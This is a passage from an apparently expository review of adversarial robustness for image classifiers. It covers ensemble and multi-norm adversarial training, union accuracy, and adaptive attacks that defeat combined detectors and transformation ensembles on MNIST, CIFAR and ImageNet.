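The boosted ensemble beats the ResNet-152 by 2.1 points, but the comparison favours boosting in two ways. Each of the five boosting rounds lasted 100 epochs, as long as the ResNet-152's entire training, although Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that longer training would not have helped. The ResNet-152 also used ordinary cross-entropy, while the ensemble used the new loss, which raised the robust accuracy of a single ResNet-18 by 0.9 points.

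Boosting beat a single deep network of similar size, but not a well-chosen wide one. With ordinary cross-entropy, the wide network nearly matches the boosted ensemble, and with the new loss it is one point more robust and 0.6 points less accurate on clean images. It has fewer parameters but needs more computation per image.

iGAT's main results include no single network. In an appendix, Deng and Mu compare their best ensemble with a ResNet-18 that had standard adversarial training. The ensemble kept 46.3% accuracy under PGD and the ResNet-18 kept 38.3%, even though the ResNet-18 was almost five times as large. This would be strong evidence for pooling if the baseline were typical. But the ResNet-18 in the table above, also with standard adversarial training, kept 50.95% under 20-step PGD at the same budget. That figure comes from the best point in its training, and at the end it was 46.4%,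 about the same as the iGAT ensemble.

The two ResNet-18 results come from different training recipes and differ by more than 12 points, which is more than any gain from iGAT. The eight small networks may still be an efficient use of about two million parameters, but testing that would require a well-trained single network with the same total number of parameters, not a ResNet-18. Deng and Mu report 163 epochs for ADP with iGAT and 691 for ADP alone, and conclude that iGAT trains faster. However, iGAT normally starts from an ensemble already trained with another method, so the 163 epochs may not include all the training.

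## Benchmark tests of classifiers trained against many attacks

A defender can pool attacks as well as classifiers. Some defences run separate detectors for several attacks, but most of the evidence concerns single networks trained on several kinds of adversarial example. Such a network is no larger than an ordinary one, so extra size cannot explain any gain in robustness. Training on several attacks makes a network more robust to the whole set, though its accuracy on each attack is usually a few percentage points lower than if it had been trained on that attack alone. It gives much less protection against attacks that were not used in training.

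### Training on other networks' adversarial examples

Early adversarial training on ImageNet used single-step attacks because they take little compute. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a network can lower its training loss without becoming more robust, by bending its loss surface so that the attack's single gradient points in a poor direction. An Inception v3 network trained this way was 73.4% accurate under a white-box single-step attack with a budget of 16/256. Accuracy fell to 35.2% when the attacker took a small random step before computing the gradient.

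Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training examples from other networks:

1. Collect several networks that have already finished training, and keep their parameters fixed.
2. For each batch, choose either one of these networks or the network in training.
3. Compute single-step adversarial examples on the chosen network and replace half of the batch with them.
4. Update the network in training on the mixed batch.

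The network in training cannot weaken examples that come from a fixed network, so it has to learn to classify them correctly. To test the result, Tramèr and colleagues ran five attack methods on three networks that had played no part in training, and on those three together, which made 20 transfer attacks. These are the ImageNet accuracies, in per cent:

| Network | Training | Clean | White-box single step | Strongest transfer attack |
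|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 78.0 | 30.4 | 48.8 |
| Inception v3 | Single-step adversarial | 78.0 | 73.4 | 59.2 |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 76.4 | 70.0 | 66.0 |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three fixed networks | 75.8 | 56.7 | 66.6 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 80.4 | 49.3 | 55.6 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Single-step adversarial | 80.2 | 78.6 | 65.5 |
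| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 79.8 | 74.0 | 73.0 |

Ensemble adversarial training scores about seven points higher than single-step adversarial training under transfer attack. It does not help against stronger white-box attacks, which did about as much damage as before when they began with a random step or took several steps.

The number of networks in the pool also contributes little to the gain. Adding a third fixed network raised accuracy by 0.6 points under transfer attack but lowered it by 13.3 points under the white-box single-step attack, because the classifier being trained then used its own adversarial examples less often. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from separating the adversarial examples from the classifier being trained, and that the diversity of the examples adds a marginal improvement.

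A public contest in 2017 tested the method against attacks that its designers had not chosen. An Inception ResNet v2 network trained this way placed first among 70 entries in the opening round, averaging 95.3% accuracy on an easy subset of ImageNet. After its designers released it, many teams built their final entries on it. The winner of the final round also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell as low as 11.8% under some attacks. Another entry, which randomly perturbed images before passing them to the released network, was at least 53.6% accurate under every attack.

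### Union accuracy

An accuracy of 53.6% against each attack separately can overstate a classifier's robustness, because an attacker may use a different attack on each image. Union accuracy accounts for this by counting only the images that the classifier labels correctly under every attack.

Suppose a classifier correctly classifies ten unaltered images. An ℓ∞ attack fools it on images 1, 2 and 3, an ℓ2 attack on images 3 and 4, and an ℓ1 attack on images 4, 5, 6 and 7. Its accuracy under the three attacks is 70%, 80% and 60%, an average of 70%. It withstands all three attacks only on images 8, 9 and 10, so its union accuracy is 30%. If the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks had succeeded only on images where the ℓ1 attack also succeeds, the union accuracy would have been 60%, the highest possible with these three accuracies.

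*Auto-ART* (2026) reports tests of ten RobustBench models under several norms. Their average robustness across the norms was 12.3 points below their ℓ∞ robustness, and their robustness under the worst norm was 23.5 points below it. Leaderboards that use a single norm do not measure these gaps. Models trained against ℓ∞ attacks were consistently weakest under ℓ1.

### Averaging, taking the worst, and multi steepest descent

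Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two ways to train against several norms. Both begin by running a separate attack for each norm p, which gives a perturbation δ_p. The "avg" strategy trains on all of them, and the "max" strategy trains only on the one with the highest loss:

avg: minimise over θ the mean over p of L(θ, x + δ_p, y)

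max: minimise over θ the maximum over p of L(θ, x + δ_p, y)

The max strategy matches union accuracy more closely, since one successful attack is enough to lose an image. Its weakness is that each attack searches alone. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combine the searches into one, which they call multi steepest descent, or MSD:

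1. Start with no perturbation.
2. From the current perturbation, take one step for each norm. The ℓ∞ step moves every pixel value by the same amount, the ℓ2 step follows the gradient, and the ℓ1 step changes only a few pixel values with large gradients.
3. Project each result back into the budget for its own norm.
4. Keep the result with the highest loss and repeat from step 2.

The search can switch norms at every step, so a step chosen for one norm can help it escape a point where a search using only another norm would have stalled. The final perturbation still stays within the budget of at least one norm.

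Maini and colleagues compared the three strategies on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and budgets of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. They ran a broad set of attacks, with and without gradients, on 1,000 test images. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
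| ℓ1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Max | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Avg | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

All three pooled strategies have higher union accuracy than any network trained on one norm. MSD's union accuracy is only a point below its accuracy under ℓ∞ alone, so the ℓ∞ attack also defeats nearly all the images that the other two attacks defeat.

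MSD was also easier to tune. On MNIST, it exceeded 50% union accuracy in about 40% of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried, while max exceeded 40% union accuracy in only a tenth of them. Max beat avg on MNIST but lost to it on CIFAR-10, so neither is reliably the better choice.

The scores depend heavily on the evaluation. The MSD network for MNIST scored 65.2% under the attacks that Tramèr and Boneh used, without random restarts, but 58.4% under the broader set with ten restarts. When another team later retrained the CIFAR-10 networks with the published code and ran AutoAttack at the same budgets, union accuracy was 41.6% for MSD, 37.6% for max and 36.6% for avg. MSD still led, but its lead shrank from 6.4 points to 4.0.

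*S2O* (2026) extends an existing multi-norm method with a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights. It reports the best union accuracy to date for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets.

### The price of covering several attacks

A network trained on several attacks is usually less robust to each of them than a network trained on that attack alone. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this trade-off is unavoidable in some problems. In their example, each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature equals the label, 1 or −1, in 95% of cases, and each of 10,000 weak features is a random number with a mean of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

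A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.04 cannot change the feature's sign, but an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 2 can apply its whole budget to that feature and reverse the answer every time. A classifier that adds up the weak features is 98% accurate. The sum's typical size is 200, and the ℓ1 attack can change it by only 2. The ℓ∞ attack can change every feature by 0.04 and the sum by 400, which cuts accuracy to 2%. By the theorem, no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over these two attacks, the same as always giving one answer. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations.

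Results on photographs are less extreme. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 7.8, the network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks was 71.0% accurate against them, and the network trained only on ℓ1 attacks was 66.2% accurate against those. The max strategy scored 65.7% and 62.5%, which is 5.3 and 3.7 points lower, but it raised union accuracy to 61.1%, from 53.1% for the ℓ1 network and 16.4% for the ℓ∞ network. Tramèr and Boneh put the usual loss at 5 to 10 points across their experiments.

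Training against several attacks does not always make a network less robust to one of them than training against that attack alone. In the table above, MSD is 2.7 points less accurate than the ℓ∞ network under ℓ∞ attack, but 2.7 points more accurate than the ℓ2 network under ℓ2 attack. Its main disadvantage relative to the ℓ2 network is that its clean accuracy is 9.1 points lower. The table does not allow a meaningful comparison under ℓ1 attack because the ℓ1 network failed. It was 69.1% accurate under the PGD attack used to train it but only 7.9% accurate under the full set of ℓ1 attacks, which suggests gradient masking.

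Masking also explains the much larger loss of ℓ∞ accuracy on MNIST, where the MSD network was 62.7% accurate under ℓ∞ attack and the network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks was 90.3% accurate. Most pixels in these images are completely black. A network trained against an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 learns filters that ignore any value below about 0.3, so the attack cannot activate them at a black pixel. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels above the threshold, but the gradient is zero until they cross it, so PGD cannot use it to choose which pixels to change.

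Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained on all three norms learn the same filters. These networks resist ℓ∞ attacks but only appear to resist attacks in the other two norms. In the tests by Maini and colleagues, for example, the avg network was 66.5% accurate under ℓ1 PGD but 45.4% under an ℓ1 attack that uses no gradients. Training against PGD can therefore reward gradient masking, even though PGD is a strong attack on most networks.

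The conflicts increase with the number of attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) covers 21 attacks. In its experiments, a CIFAR-10 network with ℓ∞ robustness was trained for three more epochs on one attack at a time. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, which change images in other ways, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to the norm-bounded ones. In one case, training on an attack lowered robustness to that same attack.

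### Player domination and adaptive budgets

Another problem with the max strategy and MSD is that they learn only from the attack with the highest loss. If the same attack always has the highest loss, the others never influence training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this player domination in *Cooperation or Competition* (2023), which treats the attacks as players in a bargaining game over the direction of each parameter update.

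They prove that it happens for a linear classifier on data similar to the example with strong and weak features. If the ℓ∞ budget is large enough relative to the other two, the ℓ∞ attack has the highest loss on every input in every round, and training fails to settle. Suppose a weak feature has a mean of 0.1 times the label and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.2. While the feature's weight is positive, the attack shifts the mean to −0.1 times the label, so retraining makes the weight negative. The attack then reverses direction and shifts the mean to 0.3 times the label, so retraining makes the weight positive again.

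This proof assumes that the classifier is completely retrained in each round, whereas a neural network changes gradually during training. A second theorem reaches the same conclusion for gradient-based training of linear models, under strong assumptions about the losses. The avg strategy converges under those assumptions because it always takes every attack into account.

The proposed remedy, AdaptiveBudget, changes the training budgets for each batch. It uses the length of the loss gradient to measure how strongly each attack's examples affect the parameters. It then takes the attacks with the longest and shortest gradients and multiplies each one's budget by its gradient length divided by the middle length. If the lengths are 6 for ℓ∞, 3 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ1, the ℓ∞ budget doubles, the ℓ2 budget stays the same and the ℓ1 budget falls by a third. Strengthening the dominant attack is meant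 to make the network learn to handle it sooner, so that another attack can dominate in a later round.

These are the union accuracies that Wang and colleagues report, before and after adding AdaptiveBudget:

| Strategy | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 21.2% → 61.3% | 37.6% → 42.9% | 12.2% → 20.6% |
| MSD | 59.7% → 62.1% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 21.0% → 21.3% |
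| Avg | 55.4% → 59.2% | 36.6% → 42.5% | 16.1% → 18.9% |

The 40-point gain on MNIST is the least reliable figure in the table. Wang and colleagues used default settings for max, and their max network was only 21.2% accurate under ℓ∞ attack. Maini and colleagues had tuned theirs to reach 51.0%, and its union accuracy was 42.1% under a much broader set of attacks. The MNIST test also used only gradient-based attacks, although pooled training is known to mask gradients on that dataset.

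The CIFAR-10 gains of 1.8 to 5.9 points were measured with AutoAttack and are more convincing, though clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 2.7 points. It is less clear that the gains come from preventing domination, since the largest was for avg, which domination cannot affect. The theory also predicts that the ℓ∞ attack will dominate training, but the networks in these experiments were usually weakest under ℓ∞, as if they had been trained too little against it. A simpler explanation is that adaptive budgets shift effort towards whichever attack the network currently handles worst.

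### Separate parameters for separate norms

If different norms require different features, a single set of parameters may be unsuitable for combining them. An ensemble of specialists does not easily solve this problem. Tramèr and Boneh point out that two classifiers that are each robust to one type of perturbation may form an ensemble that is robust to neither, because each attack can target the member that was not trained on it.

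Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, use a mixture of experts instead, in which a small router network sends each input to one specialist. They first train one network against ℓ1 attacks and another against ℓ∞ attacks. They then join the two with a curve through the space of parameters:

φ(t) = (1 − t)² θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) ω + t² θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two networks, and t runs from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only the bend ω, using MSD at random points along the curve. Networks near each end are most robust to attacks in that end's norm, while robustness to ℓ2 attacks peaks in between. Zhang and Wang pick specialist networks from the curve that share all parameters except those in the layers that matter most for robustness.

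An attacker can try to steer an image to the specialist that handles it worst. Zhang and Wang therefore exclude any point on the curve that is weak against one norm, even if it is excellent against another. Their mixture had higher union accuracy than MSD on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It beat the strongest earlier method in the comparison by 2.37 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 on ImageNet-100. An attack designed to redirect images would be a harder test, because the router's all-or-nothing choice gives an ordinary gradient attack little information about how to change it.

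### Attacks outside the training set

Union accuracy measures robustness only to a stated set of attacks, and an attacker may use one outside it. The mildest case is an attack whose norm lies between two used in training. When Maini and colleagues removed the ℓ2 attack from MSD training on MNIST, accuracy under ℓ2 PGD fell by only 2%.

Combining familiar attacks can do more damage than using either alone. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker divide the budget, for example by spending half on ℓ∞ noise and half on rotating and shifting the image. Mixing two norms gains nothing against a linear classifier, because their effects on the score add up and half of each attack does no more harm than all of the better one. The effects of rotations do not add up in this way. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both ℓ∞ noise and rotations had a union accuracy of 65.7%, but only 56.0% accuracy against the mixed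 attack. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 83.8% and 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, give the general problem a formal definition. The defender trains against a source set S of perturbations, and the attacker uses a larger target set T that contains all of S. Their bound uses a quantity called variation, the greatest distance between the network's outputs for any two versions of the same image, averaged over images:

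V(h, T) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

The worst image in S and the worst image in T both belong to T, so the network's outputs for them differ by at most the variation, V(h, T). The average loss is therefore higher under T than under S by at most a constant times V(h, T).

The defender does not know T and can only measure variation over S. Reducing variation over S helps if keeping it small also limits variation over T. Dai and colleagues prove that it does for linear models with norm-bounded attacks, provided the model responds at least a little in every direction. For neural networks they have only measurements, which fit the same pattern. They acknowledge that the bounds can be loose.

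They turned the idea into a penalty on variation during adversarial training, and tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The targets were larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, a spatial attack that moves pixels slightly and an attack that changes colours. Each target also includes the attack used in training. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Training | Clean | Training attack | ℓ∞ at 12/255 | ℓ2 at 1 | Spatial | Union |
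|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 24.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| The same, with penalty | 72.9 | 48.8 | 33.7 | 24.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| ℓ2 at 0.5 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 6.4 | 34.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The same, with penalty | 85.2 | 67.4 | 13.4 | 40.7 | 34.4 | 11.8 |

Ordinary adversarial training gives almost no protection against the whole set of attacks. The penalty raises union accuracy (the share of inputs classified correctly under every attack) by 10 to 11 points, to slightly better than random guessing, but lowers clean accuracy by 3 to 10 points. On CIFAR-100, the gain is under three points.

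Training on a broader family of perturbations worked better. Perceptual adversarial training limits each change by a learned measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. At the larger of two training budgets, a ResNet-50 trained this way had a union accuracy of 27.8% under ℓ∞, ℓ2, spatial and colour attacks. Adding the penalty raised this to 28.8%. That test used the smaller ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and clean accuracy was only about 72%.

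The largest test of this kind is *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), which ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths each on 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks. None of the networks had trained on all nine types. The benchmark divides a network's accuracy under each attack by the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack, and multiplies by 100. A network with 30% accuracy scores 50 if the ResNet-18 has 60%.

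The best average score over all 180 attacks was 67.76. When each network was scored only on its worst attack, the best score was 3.30. Since no specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, the network with that score was right at most 3.3% of the time under its worst attack, while guessing would be right 10% of the time. Spatial attacks were generally the hardest to resist.

Pooling norms in training made little difference to the average score. The top network had trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks with extra data. The second, which scored 65.44, had the same architecture but had trained on ℓ2 attacks alone, with a million synthetic images, and its clean accuracy was 2.9 points higher. The three-norm method without extra data came third, with 63.54. Extra data therefore mattered about as much as extra norms, although it did not raise scores under the worst attack. In a separate comparison, ResNet-18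 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, perhaps because larger networks fit the training attacks too closely.

### Adding new attacks after training

Since nobody can list every attack in advance, a defender may prefer to update the network whenever a new attack appears. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied this approach in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They trained networks for 100 epochs on one attack, then for ten more each time they introduced another. Training only on the newest attack makes the network lose some of its robustness to the earlier ones.

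Their remedy again limits how far an attack can move the network's raw scores, by penalising the largest distance between the scores for the original image and for any allowed perturbation of it. They prove that a network's average losses under two attacks differ by at most a constant times the sum of the distances each attack can move these scores, plus a small sampling error. Unlike the 2022 bound, this one does not require one attack to contain the other.

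Adding the penalty to continual training raised union accuracy over ℓ2, spatial and colour attacks by 5.48%. A version that needs less compute, which measures the distance under random noise, helped the classifier generalise to new attacks in the first stage of training. It was not enough in the later stages, where the adversarial version raised union accuracy by up to 7.85%.

Continual training still leaves a period that an attacker can exploit. Dai and colleagues adopt a formal goal with two limits on the network's loss, and the looser limit applies for a fixed time after each new attack appears. During that time, the network depends on whatever robustness it has to an attack it has never trained on.

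## Adaptive attacks on combined detectors and input filters

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and screen its inputs. An input filter is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier, while a detector is meant to recognise altered images so that the system can reject them. Most filters and detectors are weak individually, so researchers have combined them. The combinations did well against static attacks, but adaptive attackers have defeated most of them with little more effort than they needed to defeat the strongest component alone.

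He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three combined defences. They drew 100 random test images from each dataset, discarded any the classifier already misclassified, and attacked the rest with full knowledge of the defence. Their attacks defeated all three defences on every remaining image.

Theirs is a minimum-norm attack, so it has no fixed budget. It minimises

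‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(F(x′), y)

The first term is the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation. J is a penalty that falls as the classifier F gets closer to the attacker's intended answer, and c sets the balance between the two terms. A 100% success rate is not very informative without a limit on the size of the perturbation, because an attacker who can change anything can replace a picture of a 4 with a picture of a 9. Distortion is the more useful measure. It is the average ℓ2 length of the successful perturbations, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

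### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) introduced a defence based on the idea that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers exploit the surplus. It uses two filters. One reduces the colour depth by rounding every pixel value to one of a few levels, which erases small changes to many pixels. The other replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which erases large changes to a few pixels.

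The combined detector runs the classifier on the original image, the rounded image and the smoothed image. It flags the image if the ℓ1 distance between any two of the three sets of class probabilities exceeds a threshold. For example, if the classifier gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 on the original but 0.3 and 0.7 on the smoothed version, the distance is 1.2, above the MNIST threshold of 0.3076. Against two static attacks, the detector correctly judged 99.74% of a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.

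Rounding removes the gradient because a tiny change to the image usually leaves the rounded image the same, so He and colleagues computed gradients on the network without the rounding step. After each update, they checked whether the rounded image fooled the classifier. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image with the least distortion. On MNIST, rounding to pure black and white raised the distortion needed to fool the classifier from 1.38 to 3.86. The median filter did not help, as the distortion needed was 1.29 with a 3 × 3 filter and 0.61 with a 5 × 5 filter. The larger filter made the classifier easier to fool.

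To defeat the combination, the attack used gradients from the unfiltered and smoothed branches together, and kept only images that passed the detector with all three branches running. The distortion required was 4.76 on MNIST, 23.3% more than for rounding alone, and 0.601 on CIFAR-10, 36% less than the 0.945 for rounding alone. The CIFAR-10 adversarial images also had a lower (less suspicious) average detector score than the clean ones, 0.168 against 0.225.

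The CIFAR-10 result is odd, since adding a component should not make a defence weaker. An image that passes the combined detector has nearly the same class probabilities with and without rounding, so it will usually fool the classifier after rounding too. The search against rounding alone must have missed smaller perturbations. A second search method also beat black-and-white rounding on every MNIST image, but with a distortion of 7.49 instead of 3.86, which confirms how much the figures depend on the attack. The 23.3% therefore comes from comparing two imperfect searches and does not precisely measure what the combination adds.

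The designers of feature squeezing acknowledged that its robustness to adaptive attackers needed more study. According to the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, they also considered an attacker who fools the classifier while keeping the detector's score low. Attackers may not need to optimize against the detector's score, however. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018), standard attacks with stronger settings got past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

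### An ensemble of specialists

The second defence, specialists+1, combines a generalist classifier trained on every class with specialists trained on only some of them. Each class has two specialists. One is trained on the classes most often confused with it under attack, and the other on the remaining classes. For the ten digits of MNIST, this makes 21 networks. If the generalist and every specialist that covers a class predict that class, the ensemble returns it. Otherwise the ensemble returns the majority vote, and a narrow majority is a sign that the image may be adversarial.

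Each class belongs to exactly one specialist in every pair, so ten specialists and the generalist can vote for it. An attacker who wants a unanimous wrong answer has to fool all 11. He and colleagues picked a wrong class at random for each image and minimised the sum of the 11 losses. The attack produced a unanimous wrong vote on every image, which gave the wrong answers the highest possible confidence, with an average distortion of 2.50.

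They report this as 81.2% more than for a single classifier, but the comparison appears to mix two kinds of attack. The percentage matches the baseline of 1.38 from the feature-squeezing test, where any wrong answer counted as a success. Forcing a specific wrong answer is harder, so some of the increase probably comes from the choice of target. In the 33 cases where the target was a class commonly confused with the true one, the distortion was 1.86, only 35% above the baseline.

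### Three unrelated detectors

Feature squeezing and specialists+1 each combine components meant to complement one another. For the third test, He and colleagues instead combined three CIFAR-10 detectors that different teams had developed separately. An image detector is a network trained to tell clean images from adversarial ones. A layer detector does the same using the outputs of the classifier's inner layers. A density detector measures how typical an image's features are in the classifier's last hidden layer. The combination rejects an image if any of the three flags it.

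The attackers folded all three detectors into one classifier by adding an eleventh class, "adversarial". Let D(x) be the highest of the three detectors' raw scores, which is positive when at least one of them flags the image. The new class gets the score

(D(x) + 1) · max F(x)

where max F(x) is the highest score of any ordinary class. If D(x) is positive, the eleventh class wins. An ordinary attack that aims for a wrong class other than the eleventh therefore fools the classifier and all the detectors at once. This raised the distortion from 0.11 for the unprotected network to 0.18, an increase of about 60%.

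To find out why three detectors added so little, they also attacked each detector separately and counted how often the results fooled the others:

| Examples made against | Fool the image detector | Fool the layer detector | Fool the density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The density detector adds almost nothing, because examples made against either of the others nearly always fool it too. Examples made against the layer detector fool the image detector 51% of the time and the density detector 92% of the time, so at least 43% must fool all three, even if the attacker knows only about the layer detector. The low rates in the bottom row do not help the defender, because the attacker chooses which detector to target.

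### How much the distortion figures prove

A sample of 100 images is large enough to refute a claim of robustness. Each successful attack shows that the defence fails on that image, and if a defence could stop the attack on 3% of images, 100 successes in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. The sample is too small to distinguish defences of similar strength. When He and colleagues rounded MNIST images to between three and seven bits, the average distortion varied from 1.33 to 1.44 with no clear trend, and they give no margins of error.

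An average distortion does not determine robust accuracy at a fixed budget. For combined feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, the average is 0.601, and the examples shown range from 0.117 to 0.617. A common ℓ2 budget on that dataset is 0.5, and the average doesn't show how many images an attacker could defeat within that budget. The three combined detectors fail more clearly, since their distortion of 0.18 is far below 0.5.

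They describe even the MNIST distortion of 4.76 as very small. A typical MNIST digit has an ℓ2 norm of about 9, so the perturbation has about half the norm of the image, although a person can still read the digit. Combined feature squeezing made the attack harder, multiplying the distortion by 3.4 on MNIST and 2.8 on CIFAR-10 compared with no defence. But the evidence suggests that combining weak filters does not produce a strong defence.

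### Many weak defences

None of these tests rules out that a much larger and more varied collection would work. Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argue in *ATHENA* that it does. Each of their weak defences is a classifier trained on images altered by one transformation, such as rotation, compression, denoising or added noise. They built 72 for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, and combined their outputs by voting or averaging.

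Individual input filters are easy to beat. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) covers five input transformations for ImageNet, the best of which had kept more than 60% accuracy in the original tests. An adaptive attack reduced that to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget used in those tests. The attack targeted each transformation separately, so the result doesn't show whether combining dozens of them would be more robust.

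Pooling helped against static attacks built on an undefended CIFAR-100 network. Under one setting of an attack that alters a few influential pixels, a randomly chosen ensemble member misclassified 52.3% of images, the averaged ensemble 34.6%, and an adversarially trained network 50.4%. But the attack budgets were small. The largest for PGD was 0.015, about half the usual 8/255, and at that budget the ensembles were already slightly worse than the best rival defence.

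Meng and colleagues then tested a majority vote of the 22 CIFAR-100 members with an attack that knew all of them:

1. Pick a member that the image does not yet fool.
2. Add a single-step perturbation of size 0.01 computed against that member.
3. Stop if the total change exceeds a set limit.
4. Record every member that the new image fools, and repeat until it has fooled enough of them.

The limit applies to dissimilarity, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation divided by the ℓ2 length of the image. If an image's pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, changing all of them by 8/255 gives a dissimilarity of 0.063. With a limit of 0.05, the attack defeated the vote on 7.4% of 500 images and fooled one of the 22 members on average. With a limit of 0.275, it defeated the vote on 71.8% and fooled 18 on average.

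Meng and colleagues give three reasons why the defence is still useful. The strongest attack takes 34 seconds per image, 170 times as long as a static attack. The perturbations are large enough for people to notice. On MNIST, an added detector caught 89.8% of the adversarial images, which brought the whole system's accuracy above 90%.

The point about visible distortion is fair, but the others are weak. Thirty-four seconds is little obstacle to a motivated attacker. The detector appears to be an adaptation of the density detector. In 2017, examples made against other detectors fooled the density detector more than 90% of the time, and the attack used here did not try to evade the new detector. The low success rate at 0.05 also comes from a crude attack. It takes single steps against one member at a time and, as printed, never checks whether a later step has restored a fooled member's correct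 answer. In a separate test with an optimisation-based attack, the success rate rose as the attacker learned about more members, although the perturbations did not get larger.

### Where the robustness of transformation ensembles comes from

In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the MNIST ensemble and divided its 72 transformations into two groups. The 14 shifts, flips and rotations are reversible, while the other 58, including compression and denoising, lose information. With a reversible transformation, an attacker can compute a perturbation on, say, the rotated image and rotate it back.

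The simpler of their two adaptive attacks targets only the ensemble member whose adversarial examples transfer best. PGD examples made with a budget of 0.3 against one reversible member fooled a different one 59.7% of the time on average. Attacking the member trained on digits shifted up and to the left cut the accuracy of a 14-member vote from 99.7% to 16.7%. Even examples made on an ordinary network outside the ensemble cut the vote's accuracy to 33.2%.

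The other attack computes a perturbation for every member that still answers correctly, merges these perturbations into one and repeats, up to a dissimilarity of 0.3. Its success depended almost entirely on how the attacker merged them. These are the accuracies of the same 14-member vote:

| Rule for merging perturbations | Single-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change at each pixel | 94.9% | 90.4% |
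| Most common change at each pixel | 63.7% | 68.1% |
| Weighted average | 21.9% | 16.7% |
| Plain average | 20.6% | 15.3% |

The averaging rules reduced robust accuracy as much as the attack on the weakest member did, with about half the dissimilarity. But anyone who had tried only the first rule would have reported 90.4% robust accuracy under adaptive attack. Such mistakes are common. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had all attempted adaptive tests. Like RobustBench's maintainers, they conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

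The irreversible members did better, though Liao and colleagues tested them only with examples transferred from the ordinary network. Under PGD, votes of 14 and 56 irreversible members were 50.8% and 48.9% accurate. Adding 56 irreversible members to the 14 reversible ones gave 45.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, votes of 14 and 56 irreversible members scored 11.9% and 10.8%, close to random guessing. Liao and colleagues conclude that the limited robustness comes from the irreversible transformations, not the number of members.

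The results on size are convincing, but voting still helped. On MNIST, the vote was about 50% accurate, 14 points higher than a randomly chosen member of the 14 irreversible ones (36.7%). It is unclear whether the irreversible members would withstand an adaptive attack. Liao and colleagues did not attempt one because they could not map a perturbation back through the transformation. However, the 2017 attack on feature squeezing had already defeated rounding, which is also irreversible, by leaving it out of the gradient calculation. The vote's accuracy under an adaptive attack would therefore probably be lower than 50%.

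The two studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The PGD budget of 0.3 is nearly three times the largest one Meng and colleagues used in their static tests on MNIST. A transformation ensemble may well resist small perturbations from an attacker who doesn't account for it, yet fail against larger perturbations or ones designed to defeat it.

### Merging detectors

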